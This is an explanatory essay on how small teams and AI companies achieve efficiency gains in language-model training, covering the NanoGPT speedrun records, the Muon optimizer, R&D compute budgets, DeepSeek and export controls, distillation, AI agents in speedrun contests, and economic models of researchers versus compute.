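Since 2024, students, independent researchers and others have competed in public to train small language models on a single machine. These contests test almost directly whether people can find efficiency gains without a company's budget, because each record comes with its code and a measured result.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the best-known contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, people race to train a model on eight H100 chips until its average error in predicting a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the training or test text. They must submit enough runs to show that the average result reaches the target.

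The contest began in May 2024 with a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained in 45 minutes. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported the latest record of 6.7 seconds, which is about 400 times faster.

Seven records cut the time by a fifth or more:

| Date | Main change | Time before | Time after | Saving |
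|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| October 2024 | Several design changes, including a new rule for how strongly units respond | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% |
| November 2024 | Extra connections that let information skip layers | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 24% |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 30% |
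| 2026 | Several changes, including a large table of short token sequences | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41% |
| October 2026 | Hints about the next token from a much larger body of text | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% |

Together these seven records account for a 50-fold speed-up. The many smaller ones, most of which saved less than 3%, account for another eightfold.

At least until 2026, most of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. Karpathy's run processed 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. To finish in 45 minutes, each chip had to do about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, already a third of its maximum of about 10^15. Faster software alone could therefore have brought roughly a threefold gain at most, unless it also used less precise numbers. By early 2025, contestants needed only 0.73 billion tokens, a 14-fold reduction, and the training time had fallen 15-fold. *Measuring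 the dark energy of AI progress*, which analyzed later records, also found that better use of the chips played a relatively minor role.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the estimated 700-fold fall in training time since GPT-2's release in 2019 includes gains from less precise arithmetic and FlashAttention. The number of operations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

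Brunborg's record is unusual because it uses parts of the machine that other contestants had left mostly idle. While the GPUs train the model, the CPUs handle a table built from 37 billion tokens of text. For each sequence of n tokens (an n-gram), the table lists the tokens that follow it. The model receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, such as some lines from *Moby-Dick*, the model's error is 0.03 to 0.19 with hints, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without them.

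Most of the benefit comes from more ordinary text, though, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. A bigger model trained for longer would probably learn many of these phrases anyway, so the sixfold speed-up achieved at this size may well shrink with scale.

The speedrun does not measure gains from better data. In January 2025, one contestant finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record, by splitting the text into tokens more efficiently. The run didn't count because it changed the token stream.

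### Borrowed and original ideas

Contestants took many of the improvements from existing work. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records, and the best time was 86 seconds, 31 times faster than at the start. METR classified these records in April. It attributed a 6.7-fold speedup to methods taken directly from papers or software libraries, a threefold speedup to methods that contestants had adapted, and a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas that began in the contest. The 30% saving from FlexAttention, for example, mostly involved moving the code to a newly released library. Contestants also borrowed from Gemma 2, one of Google's models.

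The 6.7-fold gain is therefore good evidence of what a small team can do with other people's discoveries, while the 1.6-fold gain is closer to a measure of what it can discover itself. Adapting an idea is hard to distinguish from inventing one, and METR used an AI system to help classify them, so some of the classifications may be wrong. But even fairly large errors would leave the 1.6-fold gain as the smaller of the two.

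Original ideas became more common once contestants had caught up with the literature. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, used an idea that originated in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. The record time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the changes behind that fall had not been published elsewhere.

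METR's classification also ended before the two largest savings. An earlier record had cut the time by 5% by giving the model stored information about each pair of neighbouring tokens, an idea METR traces to a 2017 paper and to work at DeepSeek. Later in 2026, contestants used a table of 84.6 million rows, and then Brunborg added the hints. N-grams are one of the oldest tools for predicting text, so this probably counts as adaptation. But one person found a nearly sixfold gain after dozens of others had searched for more than two years. Such a large gain would have been very unlikely if the easy discoveries had run out by then.

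In July, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of labour. At that rate, halving it takes about 1,100 hours, or seven months of full-time work by one person. METR considers these estimates highly uncertain. It had expected the effort behind each record to rise as the code improved, but found little sign of this.

Like the published papers, the list of records leaves out most of what failed. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) is an exception. It describes how three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. At 80 seconds a run, one machine could in principle do about 1,000 runs a day, so even a small team could get through many failures.

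### Muon, from tiny images to a trillion parameters

Muon is the clearest case of an idea that began in small contests and reached some of the largest models. During training, the proposed change to each layer is a matrix, which combines separate directions of different strengths. A few directions may be much stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that the weak ones have more influence on the model.

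Calculating the directions exactly would have been too slow. Muon instead divides the matrix by its overall size, so that every strength s is at most 1, and then repeats a short calculation five times. Each repetition changes the strengths according to the formula

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. After that, it stays between about 0.68 and 1.13 rather than settling at exactly 1.

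Jordan and collaborators chose these numbers through experiments in another speed contest, which uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. They found that the final strengths didn't have to be very close to 1, so they could choose numbers that raised weak directions quickly. The theory came from other people. The mathematician Günther Schulz published the basic calculation in 1933, and the optimizer Shampoo dates from 2018. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using the calculation to run a simplified form of Shampoo. Bernstein sent a draft to Jordan's group, which then started testing versions of the idea. The discovery needed both the theory and the experiments, each of which was very small.

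In the speedrun, Muon needed about two-thirds as much text as Adam and used less memory, while adding under 2% to the running time. These results did not establish that Muon would work in a model thousands of times larger.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, paid for tests at that scale. In 2025 its researchers reported that larger runs required adding weight decay to Muon and scaling its updates so that matrices of different shapes changed by similar amounts. They estimated that Muon with both changes needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW, a 1.9-fold gain. They used this version to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens.

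Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. In earlier tests, some attention scores had grown so large that they threatened to make training unstable, so the researchers added a step that shrinks the parameters responsible. Training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five million times as much as a speedrun entry from early 2025. METR notes that another large model, GLM-4.5, also uses Muon.

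It is less clear how large the gain is for a model the size of Kimi K2. Moonshot did not publish a matching run with AdamW, and its 1.9-fold estimate comes from much smaller models. Careful comparisons by Wen's and Qiu's teams found gains of only 1.1- to 1.4-fold at just over a billion parameters. Muon evidently works well enough for companies to use it in very expensive runs, but the saving there may be modest.

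Moonshot's additions mattered mainly for big models and long runs. A team training only small models could have used the version from the speedrun.

### Larger models and other limits

Jordan also tested how well the speedrun's other gains carry over to larger models. In October 2024, the record code trained a 124-million-parameter model about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's code. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 of the same size on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, a 2.5-fold gain. The two comparisons use different targets, so they don't give a precise rate of decline, but most of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in model size.

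A similar result comes from nanochat, Karpathy's project for training inexpensive chat models. Its *Leaderboard* ranks entries by how long eight H100s take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters) on a set of 22 tests. In January 2026, Karpathy reported a time of 3.04 hours, at a cost of about $73, and said that many of the latest improvements had come from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). Those improvements evidently helped with a larger model and a broader target than the speedrun's.

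Jordan doubts that all the methods would scale. Some restrict what the network can do, for example by limiting how extreme its predictions can be, which may hurt the performance of a large model. A company that tries such a method and finds it useless has little reason to say so. Muon is famous partly because it worked, and nobody knows how many other speedrun ideas companies have tested and dropped.

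This means the speedrun may not be a reliable guide to progress at leading companies, but that limitation matters much less to a team that only trains models about as large as those in the contest.

Other contests limit something besides time. In the NanoGPT Slowrun, run by Q Labs, everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens and the lowest error wins. There are separate categories for different amounts of compute, and the methods that succeed differ considerably between them. In *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training*, sdpmas reports that a group of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens.

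That tenfold saving in text requires a lot of compute. A single pass through the text by all the models takes about 10^19 FLOP, more than Karpathy used for his entire original reproduction of GPT-2. The method would suit a group with plenty of computing time but very little text to train on.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, held in 2026, gave contestants ten minutes of training on eight chips and required the finished model to fit into 16 megabytes. Some contestants built their entries on code from the speedrun, and at least one used an n-gram table several months before Brunborg did. Ideas spread quickly between these contests, so a record in one often depends on experiments that people ran for another. An isolated team would not have this help.

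### AI agents in the same contests

If AI systems can do this kind of research, a small team could run far more of it. The contests are now a common way to test whether they can. *Autoresearch*, another of Karpathy's projects, gives an AI agent a small training program and one chip. The agent changes the code, trains briefly and keeps the change if the error falls. METR reports that Autoresearch has found speed-ups for nanochat.

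An early test, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), measured only whether agents could reproduce improvements people had already made. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code for one speedrun record and must produce the next improvement, sometimes with hints that range from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

By early 2026, agents had helped set four official records. METR judged the changes fairly shallow, though no shallower than many recent ones by people. One agent found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. A person shares the credit for each record, and nobody published how much compute the agents used or how often they failed, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. According to a post by Wang (2026), the company Recursive used AI in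 June to cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

METR's July study did account for cost. It started agents from a record of 85.56 seconds, gave them continuous access to 32 H100s, and compared their progress with the estimated cost of human labour, about $2,500 for each 1% cut in time. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but even the best agents were better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,000. At METR's rate for human work, $3,000 would pay for a cut of little more than 1%.

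Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these attempts, even though a single run takes less than two minutes. This somewhat supports the view that progress depends on experiments. However, METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents always had chips available and so had little reason to choose experiments carefully.

Agents did better in a newer version of the contest, in which entrants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps by changing only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked on it for about two weeks. One reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

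The agents did about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or about ten weeks if eight chips ran at once. Staff at Prime Intellect, an AI company, stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they relied heavily on ideas that people were posting during the contest. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents produced no improvement.

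In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access from the same starting point of 3,290 steps. People had by then reached 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of that gap, reaching 2,726 steps in nearly nine days on eight H200s. It used about 1,700 chip-hours, an eighth of what the two earlier agents had used together.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, which may have been in the models' training data. An agent without internet access can therefore still draw on the literature, but these runs are weak evidence that it could go beyond published methods. If it can't, survivors who used stored models as researchers would face the same limit.

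The experiment gives good evidence that the quality of research matters as well as the number of experiments. Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared the models after the same number of experiments. Most of the models had found similar ideas, but the weaker ones often rejected an idea after a single poor result or a crash caused by their own code. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that had each made the result worse alone, and found that some pairs helped.

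Some models also found that they could detect smaller improvements without more runs by giving the old and new methods the same random starting numbers. Two runs with the same starting numbers still differ slightly, because GPUs do not produce exactly repeatable results, but they differ much less than runs with different starting numbers. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned this technique, and agents discovered it in 42 of roughly 100 runs. A small human team could use it to get more information from each hour on its chips.

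## How AI companies spend compute, and what companies with less of it achieve

Speedrun contestants found useful improvements on eight chips, but leading AI companies use far more hardware for research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training. That is about 100,000 times the hardware used for a speedrun entry. Companies probably wouldn't pay for so much hardware if it didn't help, so their budgets seem to support the view that gains come from experiments.

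### Where the money goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, not counting the cost of running its products. The estimate is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion.

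Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, at roughly $400 million. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour), using the middle of each range. All the final runs together cost a little under $500 million, or about 10% of the total.

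Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final runs, Denain and Wu used the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

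A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, estimated at 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Everything else |
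|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it bought from others, so the true share for its final runs may be lower than 12.3%. The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations, because chips sit idle between experiments and after crashes.

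Even so, final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, models the companies never released, and synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divided the money among these uses, and several of the uses are not a search for new methods. Generating synthetic data is closer to production than to research. A trial run that checks a settled design before the final run mostly re-tunes it, and an unreleased model may just be a product that fell short of the company's expectations.

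### Whether the spending proves a need

The large budgets suggest that these companies think their experiments are useful, because they had good reason to save money. Epoch AI cites projections which imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training its models, against revenue of $4.5 billion. A company losing that much would surely cut experiments it thought were useless.

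A company keeps buying experiments until the next one is no longer worth its price. When competition is close, getting a small improvement a month earlier may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company's budget is therefore some evidence of what its last experiment was worth, but very little evidence of how much progress it would have made with a tenth as many.

Speed also makes research more wasteful. A company that tests 20 ideas at once pays for all 20 tests. A team that tests them one at a time can use each result to choose the next test and stop when one works, so it needs fewer experiments but much more time.

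The three companies' figures give another reason for doubt. Outside its final runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. If finding good methods took a fixed amount of experimental compute, the smaller companies would have needed to spend a larger share of their budgets on it. But all three used between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their research compute outside final runs. This suggests that companies experiment in proportion to what they can afford, which could also explain the rising costs in Barnett's catalogue.

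Alternatively, the smaller companies may have needed fewer experiments because they could learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly do so, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

Major discoveries seem to come mostly from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It argues that rich companies have an advantage because they can test whether a method works at scale, though a company with less compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it.

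However, the richest companies also hire many of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. It is not possible to separate the effect of these people from the effect of their chips using the historical record. The published Transformer experiments were small enough for a team with one machine to run, so Google's researchers probably mattered more than its hardware in that case.

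### DeepSeek and the export controls

American export controls are fairly close to a natural experiment, because they restricted compute for companies that had money and skilled researchers. In October 2022, the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H800, which does as many operations per second as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States barred sales of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

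Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to data. His estimate suggests that having fewer chips had not yet led Chinese companies to better methods than foreign ones.

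DeepSeek became famous for its efficiency soon afterwards. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months and estimated the cost at $5.6 million. Several of its methods suit a company short of good chips. Multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens, so generating text takes less memory. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Earlier methods often trained a second model to estimate what score to expect, which took more memory and computation.

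For V3, DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, which mainly helped with traffic between machines, and did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. Like FlashAttention, both changes got more out of the hardware without reducing the number of operations.

DeepSeek is good evidence that skilled researchers can improve their methods despite a shortage of chips. It is much weaker evidence about small teams, because DeepSeek had far more compute than any of them. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already acquired about 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covered only V3's official training and left out earlier research and trial experiments. The official training alone would have taken about 40 years on eight H800s.

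The controls were also too easy to evade to provide a clean test. Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and Epoch AI guesses the overall gap in compute between American and Chinese developers had not changed much by April 2026. It thinks this is why the gap in capabilities had not changed much either. Even so, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap in capabilities might be widening.

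In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Staying that close with far less compute is impressive, but the Chinese companies could learn from the leaders' results.

### Copying and distillation

A company that follows others can avoid repeating most of their failed experiments. It often needs very little information to do so, because researchers can see where to direct their effort just from knowing that something is possible.

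In 2021, for instance, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew the outline of the design but not the details. Its version, trained on 64 V100 GPUs for four weeks, scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its guess for o1. The comparison is uncertain because Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, with little further training.

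Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute outside final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for experiments. A copied method also needs a new training run, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy good ideas from smaller companies. These last two points would matter much less to a group that wanted only to improve on its own previous model, not to catch up with the leaders.

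Distillation can save more than copying does, because the new model learns directly from the stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them. The table gives their scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (broader mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

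| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model came close to R1 on MATH but fell far behind on the other two tests. Training a model of that size on the 4 billion tokens once takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or six hours on eight chips at full speed.

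DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples. It scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. At least at this size, learning from a stronger model worked much better than learning by trial and error.

The six hours do not include pretraining the Qwen models, which had already trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or three years on eight chips at full speed. Distillation therefore takes very little compute for a group that already has a stronger model and a smaller pretrained one to train on its outputs. A group without the smaller model would first have to pretrain one, which takes most of the compute.

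The savings from distillation also depend on the task. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of tasks, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Smaller models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Distillation also can't replace all the reinforcement learning behind good reasoning, so followers probably still have to do some of their own.

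Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, which might amount to 100 billion tokens or more. In November 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

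### How fast followers catch up

Copying and distillation contribute to catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. An analysis posted on a forum in late 2025 estimated that this compute falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had found a fall of only about threefold a year, but their estimate covered pretraining alone and an earlier period.

The analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025 and measured them with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score in a series, it tracked the smallest amount of training compute with which any model had yet reached that score, and fitted a line to these records to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Most of the rates were between 5- and 30-fold a year, but they ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold,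 which the author rounded to 60.

One commenter objected that the result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently, a model of ordinary efficiency that matches it a few weeks later looks like a huge advance.

The author repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, so the commenter withdrew the claim that those models were the main cause. The commenter still thought the method was unreliable because the rates varied so much. But their forecasts for the following year ended up similar, at about 20-fold from the author and 13-fold from the commenter.

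Other problems probably make the estimate overstate how much training has improved. Developers may have trained newer models for the benchmarks in the index, and many newer models reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses compute that the analysis does not count.

The analysis also leaves out the training compute of any stronger model used for distillation. To check the trend, the author compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year. But Alibaba had distilled it from a larger Qwen3 model that took several times as much compute to train. A developer without that larger model could not have reduced training compute as much.

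Fast catch-up progress is therefore good news for anyone trying to match an existing model, especially if they have access to it. But it is poor evidence of how fast the same people could improve on the best available methods, because a follower can keep catching up only while someone else is ahead.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

Google DeepMind has no one far ahead to copy, so its explanation of its own progress is more relevant to discovery. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Argon scored above the company's usual trend, and Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

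The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

If progress did not speed up while AI took over so much of the coding, writing code was probably not the main bottleneck. The bottleneck could have been experiments, since faster programming does not shorten a training run. But people may also have spent the time they saved checking the AI's work. Argon's score also has more than one possible explanation. More compute could have helped researchers find better methods by letting them run more experiments, or it could simply have allowed a larger training run.

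Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit than the October report did. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This does not necessarily contradict the report. If each advance is harder to find than the last, the lab might need more and more help from AI to keep progress steady. AI assistance may also have improved between the report and the interview.

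Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Compute and AI assistance were therefore growing together, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

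## Economic models of researchers and compute

Economists who study factories also have to separate the effects of inputs that grow together, such as workers and machines. They use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Several people have written one for AI research, with researchers' labour and experimental compute as the inputs. In these models, whether a small group could keep making progress depends largely on how easily one input can replace the other.

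### Substitutes, complements and the case in between

Kwa (2026), in a note on how much AI speeds up researchers, illustrates complements with left and right shoes, and substitutes with butter and margarine. Extra left shoes are nearly worthless to someone who has run out of right ones, but someone short of butter can use more margarine. If labour and compute are substitutes, a team that loses most of its chips can make up for much of the loss by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but if they are complements, the team will spend most of its time waiting for results.

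The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between these extremes. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements and the scarcer one limits output. Between zero and one, they are still complements, though less strictly, and above one they are substitutes.

The middle case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of exactly one. A 1% cut in compute then reduces research output by a fixed percentage, however much compute is left. More researchers can always make up for lost compute, but the number needed keeps growing as compute shrinks.

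The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the formula, F is the research input, K is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ is positive when compute and labour are substitutes and negative when they are complements. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

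Research input is not the same as progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, link the two with a second formula:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and θ is a constant. If φ is below one, each further 1% improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most one, to account for the waste from doing a lot of research at the same time.

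*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates how quickly algorithmic progress gets harder by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. On that assumption, companies have had to double their research effort for each doubling of efficiency. One pair of values consistent with this is λ = 1 and φ = 0. With those values, a group with constant research input would keep improving its methods, but each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before.

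### What four companies' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can, in which case the amount of compute per employee should follow relative prices:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

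Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises only about threefold, so compute takes a smaller share of the budget. If σ is 2, compute per employee rises a hundredfold and its share grows. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

They then tried a different input. As a company's models get bigger, the experiments it needs may have to get bigger too, so they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

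E = x × K/T

T is the compute the company uses to train its main models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth the size of the main one are informative enough, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

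The two results use the same spending data but measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Raw compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure the companies appear to have been substituting compute for researchers. But models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments as the price rose, so they probably couldn't do without them.

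The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research. According to one press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. K/T is therefore always one-third in their data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

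The assumption also causes a problem in the second calculation, which uses training compute to help explain research compute. The research figures are just the training figures divided by three, so the two cancel out and the −0.10 describes only how headcount moved with prices. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit comes from deriving one set of figures from the other.

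The assumed amounts also look far too low. In a discussion of an early version, one commenter calculated that the method gave OpenAI about $30 million of research compute for 2023 and 2024 together, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied, correctly, that σ would not change if every amount were off by the same proportion, but nobody knows whether the proportion was the same in 2016 as in 2024. The labor data also have problems, since the headcounts include sales and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

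Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is less stable than their second, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. At 0.89, researchers and compute are no longer substitutes, and the result is statistically compatible with Cobb-Douglas. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it.

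One argument for the second version is that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the main models should not have changed the answer, yet the answer changed completely. This argument assumes that one of the two versions is right, and both could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other researchers, calls the findings inconclusive, and that seems right.

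### What a moderate cut in compute would do

Even without knowing σ, one can estimate how much research a company would lose if it had slightly less compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated that losing 1% of compute reduces research input by about 0.67%. The 0.67 is their guess at compute's share of research spending, which they put between 0.59 and 0.75.

If companies spend their money well, an input's share of spending can be used to estimate its importance to research. A company that got more research from another dollar of chips than from another dollar of salaries would buy more chips until the two returns were equal. At that point, if compute takes two-thirds of the budget, it also accounts for two-thirds of the gain in research when both inputs grow by the same small percentage. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with this weight, cutting compute to a fifth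 would cut research input to about a third.

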